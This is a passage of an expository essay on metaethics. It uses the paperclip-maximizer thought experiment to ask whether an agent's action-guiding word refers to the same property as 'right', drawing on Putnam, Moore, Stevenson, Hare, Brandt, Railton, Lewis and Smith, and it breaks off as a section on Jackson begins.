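# Do "right" and a paperclip maximizer's counterpart word refer to the same thing?

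## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A paperclip maximizer, or Clippy for short, is an imagined agent, of any level of intelligence, whose only final goal is for there to be more paperclips. It began as an example in discussions of artificial intelligence and is now also used in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. The question is whether the word that guides Clippy's choices could refer to the same thing as the English words "right" and "should". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discussed this question in terms of paperclips in 2008, but the ideas behind it go back to G. E. Moore's 1903 argument about defining "good".

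### The steel

Suppose that a human and Clippy share control of enough steel to make either two hundred ambulances or about five hundred million paperclips, but not both. Both know what would follow from either use, including how many patients would reach a hospital in time and how many paperclips would be made. The human concludes that they should build the ambulances. Clippy concludes in favor of the paperclips, using a word that plays the same role in its reasoning as "should" plays in the human's. We can call this word clippy-should. The label does not settle whether the two words refer to the same thing.

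Clippy can predict exactly which options people will call right, but that does not settle whether Clippy or the human has made a mistake. A person can likewise know what a community calls holy without thinking anything holy. Stipulating that the two agree on every fact does not settle it either, because if there are facts about what is right, a human and Clippy who differ over the steel may not agree on every fact. We can fairly assume only that they agree on whatever they can state without using either "should" or clippy-should.

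One possible answer is that the two words refer to a single property, as "snow" and "neige" refer to a single substance. If so, at least one of the human's and Clippy's conclusions about the steel is false, because the steel can go to only one use. This position is familiar for human speakers. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of human practices and thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes one of them, Richard Boyd, on "a single objective property which we're all talking about" when we use "good" in moral contexts. But Boyd's "we" refers to humans, so a realist who wanted to include Clippy would have to explain what ties Clippy's word to that property.

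If instead the words refer to different properties, both conclusions may be true. Either party could still make mistakes, since the human might misjudge what is right and Clippy might choose a wasteful way to bend wire, but neither would be denying what the other asserts. The nearest human comparison is a crude subjectivism on which a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. If Jane calls meat-eating wrong and Eric calls it permissible, she reports that she disapproves of it, he reports that he does not, and both reports can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection is that this makes plain cases of moral disagreement merely apparent. The objection may not carry over to Clippy, since people who are sure that Jane and Eric disagree may be much less sure that a human and a paperclip maximizer do.

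Describing may also not be the main job of either word. Charles Leslie Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) held that the "major use" of ethical judgments is "not to indicate facts, but to create an influence". On this kind of view, comparing what the words refer to misses most of what they do. Their practical role is more important, meaning the part a word plays in settling what its user does, whatever the word refers to. "Should" and clippy-should are alike in practical role by construction, because the example identifies clippy-should by that role. Much of the disagreement between people who give the other two answers is about whether having similar practical roles makes two words refer to the same thing.

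### Meaning and reference

The reference of a word is the thing or property it picks out, as distinct from how speakers think of that thing or property. "Water" refers to H2O, although for most of the word's history its users knew no chemistry and thought of water as a clear liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain. Speakers can understand two expressions differently even though both pick out the same things, as with "creature with a kidney" and "creature with a heart." Philosophers long assumed that if two speakers understood a word in the same way, it had to pick out the same things for both.

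Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that it can happen. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where the inhabitants even speak English. They call the liquid in their lakes and seas "water", and it looks and behaves like water under normal conditions, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same in both places, but after analyzing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

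Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. He imagined a typical English speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth who were exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings. The Earth speaker's word still referred to H2O and the counterpart's to XYZ, though their scientific communities would have taken about fifty years to find this out. So what went on in the speakers' minds did not fix what their word referred to. Putnam explained that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass and the other local samples. Finding out what counts as the same liquid is a matter for science and may take any amount of investigation.

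A rigid designator, a term Putnam took from Saul Kripke, is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. On Putnam's view, "water" is rigid because we should say that lakes of XYZ in an imagined world contain no water, whatever the people there call XYZ.

The water example bears on the steel example in two ways. First, the human's "should" and Clippy's might feel the same from the inside and settle deliberation in the same way, yet refer to different things, as the duplicates' words did in 1750. These similarities therefore don't show that the words share a reference. Second, people can differ greatly over what to apply a word to and still use it to refer to the same thing. An English speaker of 1750 who came upon XYZ might well have called it water, while a chemist of 1850 would have refused. Putnam's view is that both used the word for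 the same liquid and the earlier speaker was mistaken. So a difference in how the human and Clippy apply their words need not be a difference in reference.

Local samples and their chemistry clearly fix what "water" refers to. It is much harder to say what fixes the reference of "right", and the main theories of the last fifty years disagree about it. Putnam pointed to another source of reference, which seems unavailable for Clippy's own word, clippy-should. He wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his "elm" referred to elms because he could rely on other speakers who knew the difference. Clippy can likewise borrow the human word "right" and use it to talk about what humans talk about. But it uses clippy-should to settle what to do, and deferring to human experts does not fix what that word refers to.

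The two stories also end differently. Once the travellers between the planets have learned the chemistry, they have nothing left to quarrel over, and each side can adopt a second word. The human and Clippy would still both want the steel, even if they found out that their words referred to different properties. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later built a moral version of Twin Earth around this sort of contrast.

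The question is about reference rather than "meaning", because a word can refer to different things and still arguably have the same meaning. When two people each say "I have a headache", "I" refers to a different person each time, yet most of us would say the word means the same thing. Putnam considered treating "water" this way, with one meaning and two references, but decided against it. Someone might treat "should" this way and say that it means the same for Clippy as for us but refers to something else. They would still be answering that the references differ.

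### Two kinds of definition

Much of the argument about "right" is over definitions, so it matters what a definition is meant to do. An analytic definition is meant to be true because of what the word already means. The usual example is "A bachelor is an unmarried man". Anyone who understands the word can see that this is true, and no survey of bachelors could refute it. "Water is H2O" is not analytic, since people understood the word "water" for centuries without being able to see that water is H2O.

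A reforming definition proposes a clearer or more useful meaning and admits that it may depart from present usage. Astronomers adopted one for "planet" in August 2006. The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2006) noted that the word originally described "wanderers", known only as moving lights in the sky. It resolved that a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a "dwarf planet". There had been no binding definition before, so Pluto's status changed because of the new definition, not because of a discovery that it had failed an old one.

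Rudolf Carnap described the general method in 1950 and called it "explication". One replaces an inexact concept with an exact one that is similar to it, fruitful and, where possible, simple. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap held that the replacement cannot be correct or incorrect in the sense of capturing the old concept exactly, because the old concept was not exact enough for that. Velleman (1988) discusses an example from ethics, "the strategy of reforming definitions" in the work of Richard Brandt, who did not claim that his definition of "good" was what the layman has in mind.

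The standing objection comes from Peter Strawson, who complained in 1963 that to lay down rules for a new scientific concept is "to change the subject", not to solve a philosophical problem about the old one. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that the complaint extends to any proposal to attach a new meaning to an existing word. It applies to the steel example too. If humans defined "right" as "whatever guides an agent's choices", right and clippy-right would be the same thing, and if they chose a narrower definition that mentions human welfare, the two would differ. Under either definition, we would still not know whether the words as humans and Clippy now use them refer to the same thing. A defender of reforming definitions may reply that present usage is too unsettled to contain an answer, so the best we can do is make some decision about the word.

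### Two kinds of disagreement

People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of a couple in which one partner believes their anniversary is in June and the other believes it is in July. People disagree in attitude when their aims or preferences cannot all be satisfied, which can happen even if they share all the same beliefs. Stevenson, who at first called this "disagreement in interest", illustrated it with two people planning an evening together, one of whom wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony.

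Stevenson added that neither party is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Later philosophers have mostly dropped that condition, since two people who have never heard of each other can have conflicting aims. The condition makes no difference in the case of the steel, where the two parties have to deal with each other.

Some philosophers would not count a clash of aims as disagreement. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, begin from a "simple view" on which two people disagree just in case one believes a claim to be true and the other believes that it isn't. On this view, if the two words refer to different properties, the human and Clippy do not disagree over the steel. Their aims conflict on any of the three answers, whether or not that counts as disagreement. The dispute is over whether their beliefs conflict as well.

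### What hangs on the answer

If both words refer to one property, there is a truth about the steel that argument or evidence could reveal, and whoever has it wrong could in principle learn better, though they might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moral disagreements "radical" if they would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Realists doubt that human beings have many such disagreements, and they explain actual disputes by ignorance of non-moral facts, self-interest, bias, lack of imagination or too little systematic reflection. Most of these explanations are hard to apply to Clippy. It knows the non-moral facts, and it cares about its own survival only as a means to paperclips, which are its one terminal value (something it values for itself and not as a means). A realist could say that Clippy has failed at some form of reflection despite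 its intelligence, that there is a truth here which it would never reach, or that such an agent is not really possible.

The last reply is more than an evasion. Clippy is a thought experiment, and anyone who argues from the mere possibility of such a disagreement, while remaining a realist about the sciences, has to explain how we know that it is possible in ethics and not elsewhere. We can easily describe a reasoner who makes no mistakes and still denies that the Earth is more than four thousand years old, but we learn nothing about geology from being able to describe one.

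If the words refer to different properties, evidence can still settle many questions. The human and Clippy could agree that ambulances are the right use of the steel and that paperclips are the clippy-right use, but each would act exactly as before. Neither could offer an argument the other had overlooked. They could bargain or fight over the steel, or one could try to change what the other wants.

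If the words mainly serve to influence, the prospects of agreement depend on where the conflicting attitudes come from. In Stevenson's example, the friend who wants to go to the cinema points out that a Garbo film is showing, and the other, who admires Garbo, may then want to go too. Here a new belief changes a preference. But Stevenson also imagined two people arguing about public relief for the poor, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold, who might know all the consequences and still disagree. He thought no rational method could settle such a dispute, though a moving description of poverty might, by changing the colder person's temperament. Clippy has no temperament that such a description could change. Facts about ambulances would persuade it only if they affected paperclip production, for example if enough of the patients were steelworkers who would go back to the wire mill.

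## Moore, Stevenson and Hare on defining "good" (1903–1965)

One way to find out what a moral word refers to is to define it. If "good" means "pleasant", it refers to pleasantness, and someone who uses the word to mean "desired" is talking about something else. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that every attempt to define "good" fails.

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) considered two philosophers, one who defines "good" as "pleasant" and another who defines it as "desired", each trying to prove the other wrong. The most the second can prove is that what people desire is not pleasure. The first can accept this psychological result without changing their mind about what is good. Moore compared them to two people, one of whom defines a triangle as a circle and the other as a straight line. They can agree that a straight line is not a circle, so one of them must be wrong, but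 they have no way to show which. The philosophers might instead be reporting how most people use "good", but Moore thought it absurd to tell someone to act in a certain way on that basis.

A human who defined "right" as "what promotes human welfare" and a Clippy that defined it as "what increases the number of paperclips" would be in the same position. Either could prove that ambulances are not paperclips, and the other would agree.

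### The open question argument

Moore's best-known argument against defining "good" goes as follows when we apply it to "good means pleasant":

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then "Is what is pleasant good?" asks the same thing as "Is what is pleasant pleasant?"
3. Nobody who understands the words can wonder whether what is pleasant is pleasant.
4. People who understand the words can wonder whether what is pleasant is good.
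5. So the two questions differ, and "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".
6. The same reasoning works against any other definition that someone might offer.
7. So "good" cannot be defined.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* calls a question open if understanding the language is not enough to answer it. "Are bachelors untidy?" is open, but "Are bachelors unmarried?" is not. Moore's own example was a more complicated definition, on which a thing is good if we desire to desire it. Asking whether it is good to desire to desire something makes as much sense as asking whether the thing itself is good. If the definition were correct, the first question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire it?" Moore thought that nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind.

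Moore considered the possibility that "good" has no meaning, but rejected it because everyone understands the question "Is this good?" He concluded that "good" refers to a simple property, one without parts that a definition could list. He compared it to yellow. We can describe the light that makes people see yellow, but a person who has never seen the color will not learn what yellow is from that description.

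Moore denied only that we can define "good" by analyzing it into parts, as we might define a horse by its legs, head, heart and liver. He allowed that a writer can announce a new sense for the word and that a dictionary can report that Germans say "gut". His argument therefore doesn't rule out reforming definitions. An astronomer in 2006 could ask whether a body that met the new conditions was a planet in the old sense, but the question was no objection to the new definition.

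Moore used "right" for whatever leads to good results, so he thought "right" could be defined in terms of "good". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument works just as well on "right", since we can grant that an act maximizes pleasure and still ask whether it is right.

If Moore was correct, whether Clippy and the human are talking about the same thing depends only on whether Clippy has the same simple property in mind, not on which word it uses. Moore's evidence that people have this property in mind was introspection. He thought that anyone who asked themselves whether pleasure is, after all, good would notice that they were not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. It is hard to see how we could find out whether Clippy has the property in mind, because we cannot introspect on its behalf, and Moore did not explain what makes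 a thought about goodness rather than some other simple property.

### Objections to Moore

William Frankena, an American philosopher, objected in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1939) that Moore had assumed what he set out to prove. Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying good with some other property, such as pleasantness. But this is a mistake only if good and pleasantness are different properties, which is what Moore and his opponents disagree about. Someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" can also deny that the question "Is what is pleasant good?" is really open, and say that people who wonder about it have not noticed what they mean.

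Frankena's charge is stronger against the name "fallacy" than against the numbered argument. We can observe people wondering whether pleasant things are good, so Moore does not have to assume that they do. His opponents can reasonably doubt whether this shows that "pleasant" and "good" differ in meaning.

Doubt about a proposed definition of "good" might not show that the definition is wrong, because a correct definition can be unobvious. By definition, second cousins share great-grandparents but no grandparents, yet many people who use the term correctly would have to think before agreeing. If their hesitation showed that the definition was wrong, no definition could be both correct and informative, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis. A defender of Moore can reply that people soon work out the answer about cousins, whereas they have wondered for more than two thousand years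 whether pleasure is good. But a correct definition of "good" might be far longer and harder to recognize, and Yudkowsky later gave this kind of answer to Moore. Stevenson also warned against expecting a good definition to feel like no change. He said that a clarified question is identical with the original only as a man is identical with the child he used to be.

Even if Moore was right that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, he could be wrong that they refer to different properties. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance.

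The logician Arthur Prior, in a chapter also called *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thought that Moore had caught some of his opponents in an inconsistency but had not refuted their view. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" cannot consistently present "pleasure is good" as an important moral discovery, but they can keep the definition if they stop calling it a discovery. According to the philosophers Nuccetelli and Seay, there is now a consensus that Moore did not refute every view on which moral properties are natural. Many still accept the open question argument against the narrower view that moral words have analytic definitions in natural terms.

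### Stevenson on emotive meaning

Stevenson agreed with Moore that the question stays open, but he didn't think that this revealed a simple property. He started from three things people expect of the most important sense of "good". They expect to be able to disagree about whether something is good, they expect anyone who recognizes something as good to become more inclined to favor it (he called this "magnetism"), and they expect that science alone cannot settle what is good. He rejected "desired by me", a definition he took from Hobbes, because speakers who used it would not contradict each other, just as Jane and Eric did not. He also rejected "approved by most people", which he attributed to Hume, because a person can know that the majority approves of something and feel no pull toward it.

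By this standard, Clippy does not think that building ambulances is good. Clippy can predict that humans will call it good, but this does not incline Clippy to build any. The word that has magnetism for Clippy is "clippy-should".

Stevenson explained magnetism by what he called emotive meaning, a word's lasting tendency to arouse feelings because of how people have used it. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same women, but a woman of fifty-nine would be more offended to be called an old maid. "Good" has a pleasing emotive meaning, which makes it useful for getting other people to favor something. A mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" is trying to make this true rather than reporting a fact, since she would hardly bother to say it if it were already true. Stevenson thought "it's a good thing to be neat" would have about the same effect.

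This gave him an answer to Moore. On Stevenson's view, someone who asks whether a thing is good is asking for influence. However many facts I know about the thing, I can still ask for influence on my attitude toward it, so the question stays open. Stevenson expected some readers to object that they wanted a special kind of truth, not influence, and he replied that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

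Stevenson's account fits an argument between two people better than someone thinking alone. If Clippy were the only agent on its planet, it would have nobody to influence, but it would still use clippy-should to decide where to send the steel. Stevenson could say that Clippy is influencing itself, but it's not clear why it would need to if it already wants paperclips above all else.

### Stevenson's theory of disagreement

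Moore's rival definers could not refute each other, and Hobbes's speakers did not even contradict each other. Stevenson thought both problems came from treating moral judgments as descriptions. If two people use "good" only to describe, they can disagree only in belief. But when one person calls something good and another calls it bad, each is trying to change what the other favors, so they disagree in attitude whatever they believe.

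He held that ethical disagreement is of this kind, although differences in belief often cause it. He compared the facts that people cite in a moral argument to the reason in "Close the door, we'll catch cold", which can lead someone to close the door but is not evidence that the command is true. Two people arguing over public relief may agree on the facts and still disagree because they differ in temperament, or because self-interest divides them, as when one is poor and unemployed and the other is rich.

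On Stevenson's theory, the human and Clippy disagree about the steel as fully as any two people could, and we can say so without knowing what "should" and clippy-should refer to. Many people will find this incomplete, because when we think someone is wrong about cruelty, we usually think they are mistaken, not only that we want them to change. Stevenson's theory explains why we would keep arguing with them, but it leaves nothing for them to be mistaken about once they know all the facts.

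### Persuasive definitions

Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, applied the same ideas to definitions. A persuasive definition changes what a word describes but keeps the feelings it arouses, so those feelings are directed at something new. His example was the word "culture". ICAR, a French research laboratory, retells a version of it in its entry *Definition (4)*. Two people are discussing a friend. One points to gaps in the friend's education, conversation and reading, and concludes that he is not cultured. The other answers that culture in the true sense is imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has plenty of. Neither has learned anything new about the friend. The second speaker wants him to get the admiration people already give to whatever they call culture. Speakers can do this without realizing it, and phrases such as "the true sense" are often a sign of it.

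Stevenson had already found an example among the definitions of "good". Some philosophers define a good thing as one that most people would approve of if they knew all about it. An aristocrat with a low opinion of most people's tastes would reject this definition, which Stevenson called "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition".

He would likewise say that a new definition of "right" redirects people's approval, even though it looks like a report about the word. Suppose someone announces that "right", properly understood, means "what increases the well-being of sentient creatures". Most of us already approve of whatever we call right. If we accept the definition, we will start to approve of anything that increases well-being, including things we had not cared about before, such as better conditions for chickens.

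This only works on people who approve of whatever the word is applied to. A human could tell Clippy that a paperclip, in the true sense, is anything that holds things together, and that an ambulance service holds a town together. But Clippy wants bent wire, whatever anyone calls it, so it would still want the steel.

A persuasive definition is not necessarily a bad one. Someone who offers a reforming definition of "right" and says openly that it is a proposal deceives nobody. But they still have to explain why we should approve of the things that fit their definition, and the definition itself doesn't provide a reason.

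### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare told a story that later writers on moral disagreement often discuss. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book of their language. The book tells him their most general word of praise, which happens to be "good". When he uses it, the islanders understand that he is praising someone and are surprised only by the people he picks. He applies the word to meek, gentle people who do not collect many scalps, while they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more than average.

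Plunkett and Sundell (2013) object to the stereotype in the story, but they add a conversation to it in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. An islander says it would be good for him to kill more people, because it is good to collect as many scalps as possible. The missionary answers that neither killing people nor collecting scalps is good. Most of us would say that the islander and the missionary disagree and are not talking past each other.

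Hare asked what would follow if "good" stood for the features that lead each side to apply it. In the missionary's English it would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and in the islanders' language it would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". Both could then be speaking the truth, and they would not be disagreeing. Since they do disagree, Hare inferred that they mean the same thing by "good", in that both use it to commend. He allowed that "good" also conveys information to people who know a speaker's standards, but he thought commending was its primary meaning, because that meaning stays the same when the standards change.

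Hare's view differed somewhat from Stevenson's because Hare distinguished telling someone to do something from getting them to do it. If I commend honesty to you, you can understand me without being influenced at all. Hare also thought we commend things to guide choices, including our own, so his theory also applies to an agent thinking alone. According to *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, views such as Hare's largely replaced Stevenson's after the 1950s because philosophers thought them less open to objection.

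If Hare was right, a grammar book of Clippy's language should translate clippy-should as "should", because both words guide choices. The human and Clippy would then mean the same thing and disagree about the steel. But their words could share a meaning without referring to the same property, so there might still be no fact about the steel that either had missed.

Hare's inference assumes, among other things, that the missionary and the islanders really disagree and don't only seem to. This is easy to believe of two groups of humans but harder to believe of a human and Clippy.

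The argument also requires that people who disagree in using a word mean the same thing by it. Disagreement in attitude doesn't guarantee this. Two people who share no language can want the same boat for different purposes, and each can try to stop the other from taking it. Hare's argument works only if the missionary is rejecting what the islander said, not just opposing what he wanted. Plunkett and Sundell deny that even rejecting what someone said requires a shared meaning, since the two people may be arguing over how to use the word.

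Finally, the shared meaning has to be commendation, not a shared reference. Hare assumed that if "good" described things, each side's standards for applying it would settle what it described. Putnam's later work on "water" gives a reason to doubt this, since speakers can misapply a word without changing what it refers to. A moral realist can say that the islanders' "good" refers to goodness and that they are badly mistaken about what has it. This would explain the disagreement as well as Hare's theory does, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is correct.

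### The Frege–Geach objection

The logician Peter Geach raised a different problem for Stevenson and Hare in articles of 1960 and 1965. He credited the point behind it to Gottlob Frege, who had observed that a sentence can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Consider this inference:

1. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

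The inference is clearly valid. Someone who asserts the second line condemns lying, but someone who asserts only the first line does not, and could even see nothing wrong with lying. So if "lying is wrong" means what it does because the speaker uses it to condemn lying, it seems to mean different things in the two lines. The inference would then be invalid, like "If the money is in the bank, it is under the river mud. The money is in the bank. So it is under the river mud", where "bank" changes its meaning.

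Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher whose view descends from Stevenson's and Hare's, offered one reply in 1984. On his account, the first line also expresses an attitude, but toward a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of anyone who disapproves of lying but doesn't disapprove of getting a brother to lie. Someone who accepts the first two lines but refuses to accept the third has exactly the combination of attitudes they disapprove of, so there is something wrong with their position.

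Critics answered that this is the wrong kind of fault. A person who disapproves of gossip but gossips anyway has failed to live up to their own standards without contradicting themselves, whereas someone who accepts the first two lines and denies the third does seem to have contradicted themselves. Philosophers sympathetic to Blackburn have since tried to show how attitudes could be logically inconsistent.

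The objection also applies to arguments between the human and Clippy. Both might accept that if the steel should go to the wire mill, someone should light the furnace tonight. The human can accept this while thinking that the steel should not go to the mill. Suppose Clippy then says that the steel should go there. If "should" and clippy-should have the same content, the human has to either deny what Clippy said or accept that someone should light the furnace. If they differ in content, the human can accept Clippy's statement as true, and nothing follows about what anyone should do with the furnace. We can't tell which is the case just from knowing that both words guide choices. We would also need to know what the human has in mind when they suppose, without endorsing it, that the steel should go to the mill, and whether Clippy can suppose the same thing.

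## Definitions that revise or discover what moral words refer to (1979–1998)

Many philosophers came to accept that no short phrase in non-moral terms means the same as "good" or "right". Some still thought that a definition could specify what the words refer to, or what they ought to refer to. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton offered reforming definitions and defended them as improvements on current usage. David Lewis and Frank Jackson tried to describe what people already mean in enough detail to identify what the words refer to. None of them was writing about paperclip maximizers, but we can apply each definition to Clippy.

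### Brandt on desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt argued that the ordinary meaning of words like "good" is too vague for a study of usage to tell us what to pursue. He proposed asking instead what a person would want after thorough exposure to facts and logic, a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that could affect a desire. Nobody tells them which desires are good, because Brandt wanted the reflection to be free of value judgments. A desire that survives this process counts as rational, and Brandt suggested using "good" for what it is rational to desire.

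Suppose a man saves nearly all of his income because his family once went hungry. If thinking often enough about his pension, his bank balance and what the money could buy would stop him wanting to save so much, his desire is irrational by Brandt's standard. If he would still want to save as much, the desire is rational, even if his friends find it odd.

Brandt's main reason for the definition was that it replaces a vague question with one that evidence can answer. It also keeps a connection with motivation, since people tend to lose confidence in a desire when they learn that it would fade if they faced the facts. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt said he wanted "to keep some touch with reality", so a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually weaken it. A desire can therefore pass the test just because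 human psychology makes it too resistant to change. The book objects that Brandt cannot contrast what would "actually" happen with what might conceivably happen, because both are claims about a hypothetical case.

Clippy's desire for paperclips would easily survive Brandt's procedure. It doesn't rest on a false belief, and Clippy already knows everything about ambulances that the procedure would bring to its attention. So Brandt's definition makes paperclips good when applied to Clippy and ambulances good when applied to a typical human. These results don't conflict if we say "good for Clippy" and "good for the human". But if each party uses "good" for what it would want after facing the facts, the two words refer to different properties. This is like the case of Jane and Eric, except that a speaker can now be mistaken about what is good by being mistaken about what they would want.

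Brandt defined "wrong" separately. Roughly, an act is wrong if it would break any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for a society where they expected to spend their lives. If "people" includes Clippy, hardly anything is wrong, because Clippy would support a code only if it led to more paperclips than the alternatives. If not, many acts can be wrong, but what makes them wrong depends on the desires of a group that excludes Clippy.

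### Railton on counting everyone's interests

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, also began with what is good for one person. For any person A, he imagined A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, who makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He defined A's good as what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. This may differ from what A+ wants for themselves. For example, A+ has no wish to learn anything more, though A may badly need to.

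Railton's example was Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want him to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognizes this. Another traveler in the same condition, Tad, happens to want clear fluids and soon recovers. Railton explained the difference in how they fare by how well their wants matched their interests. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain it, because Lonnie could be entirely convinced that he needed milk.

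Railton then defined an act or practice as morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it if one had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He called this rationality from "a social point of view". To compare different people's interests, he suggested asking whether it would matter more to me to get one thing if I were A or to get another if I were B. He assumed that well-informed people would give fairly stable answers.

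Railton presented this as a reforming definition, to be judged by whether it preserves the word's use in evaluation and helps to build good empirical theories. He argued that facts about what ought to happen can explain events, since we already explain a collapsed roof by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. Similarly, a society that ignores the interests of some group risks unrest, low morale and weak authority, even while all its members believe it to be just. The resulting pressure can push the society's norms toward counting more people's interests, as in the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for the vote. He admitted that there was no steady trend, since plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

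One objection is that a historian could explain a revolt by the interests that rulers ignored without saying that it was wrong to ignore them. Railton answered that chemists explained how elements combine by their valence, and valence did not become a fiction when physicists could explain the same facts in terms of atoms. Similarly, if rightness is a matter of how far a practice serves everyone's interests, an explanation that mentions those interests already mentions rightness. This reply seems fair, but it assumes that we have accepted the definition. The explanations could all be correct even if most people use "right" for something else.

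Railton came closest to discussing an agent like Clippy when he wrote about the "sensible knave", a character from David Hume who breaks promises and steals whenever doing so benefits him. In Railton's version, the knave can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust" and add "But what is that to me?" The knave understands what justice is and uses the concept to predict how people will behave. Clippy could likewise agree that building ambulances is right in Railton's sense and still use the steel to make paperclips.

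Railton held that moral requirements apply even to agents who have no reason to follow them. He compared this with logic. Someone may hold two contradictory beliefs about a half-forgotten acquaintance and have no practical reason to sort them out, but logically they still ought not to hold both. On this view, Clippy does wrong if it takes the steel, though it may not be irrational. Clippy-should then refers to whatever best produces paperclips, which is different from what "right" refers to.

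Whether Clippy's own interests count is less clear. Railton called his standpoint "impartial yet human", but his definition mentions all potentially affected individuals. If Clippy counts as one, paperclips may well be good for it, since Clippy-Plus would want Clippy to keep pursuing them. The right use of the steel would then depend partly on Clippy's interest in it. The interests of a town full of patients would presumably outweigh those of a single Clippy, but the interests of a billion Clippies might outweigh the patients'. In that case the human and the Clippies would favor the same use of the steel, but their words would still refer to different things, because clippy-should gives the patients no weight.

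### Lewis on what "we" would value

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, defined a value as something of the right kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict can desire a drug without valuing it, if they wish they didn't want it. On his account, conditions are ideal when we are fully acquainted with the thing, which we achieve by imagining as thoroughly as we can what it would be like if it were real. Someone who has never seriously imagined having close friends is in a poor position to say whether friendship is a value.

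Lewis's definition explains how we can find out about values without a special sense for them. We imagine something as fully as possible and see whether we come to value it. The definition also explains why people are usually moved by what they recognize as values. Lewis offered it as an account of what people already mean, although he didn't expect it to be obvious to everyone who understands the word.

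Lewis also admitted that it does not fit everything people expect of values. Some expect a genuine value to be something that anyone who came to know it would have to value, whatever they were like before. He thought that nothing meets this condition, so strictly speaking there are no values. Loosely speaking there are many, because the things we are disposed to value come close enough to deserve the name. This makes his view more like a reforming definition than it first appears, since somebody has to decide how close a thing must come to count as a value.

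The answer for Clippy depends on who "we" are. If "we" means everyone capable of valuing anything, a single Clippy that doesn't value ambulances prevents them from being a value. If it means only the speaker, two people who seem to contradict each other about a value may both be right. Lewis preferred to include the speaker and those relevantly like the speaker, which may or may not cover all humans, depending on how alike humans are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, identifies the difficulty for such theories. If people's dispositions do not converge, it seems that either nothing is a value or some things are values for me and others for you.

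When a human speaks, Lewis's "we" excludes Clippy, and a human who fully imagined five hundred million paperclips would probably not come to value them. If Clippy's word works by the same rule, its "we" covers Clippy and any others like it. The two words would then be like "I", which refers to different people by a single rule. But Clippy may not value anything in Lewis's sense, since it wants to go on wanting paperclips only as a means to making more of them.

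In a paper for the same symposium as Lewis's, Michael Smith (1989) defined rightness by what all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned correctly. If principles of reason would lead all such creatures, including Clippy, to the same moral desires, then Clippy and the human could be talking about the same thing. Smith's example was the principle that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable unless other considerations outweigh this. If the principle is valid, anyone, including Clippy, who believes they can relieve a stranger's pain but has no desire to do so is irrational, like someone who wants an end but has no desire for the means.

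The comparison with means and ends helps less than it seems to. Clippy has an obvious use for the principle that one should desire the means to one's ends, since it would make few paperclips without following it. It has no such use for the principle about pain, and anyone who says it should accept that principle anyway is relying on the word whose reference is in question. Lewis thought nothing would be gained by counting the disposition to have certain values as part of "rationality". Smith accepted that if no principle of this kind is valid, every judgment that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false. He thought we could then either live with the error or revise our concept of rightness, perhaps by making it relative.

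### Jackson on the place of a word in a theory

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson defined the moral words all at once, by their connections with each other and with everything else, whereas Moore had tested definitions of "good" one at a time.

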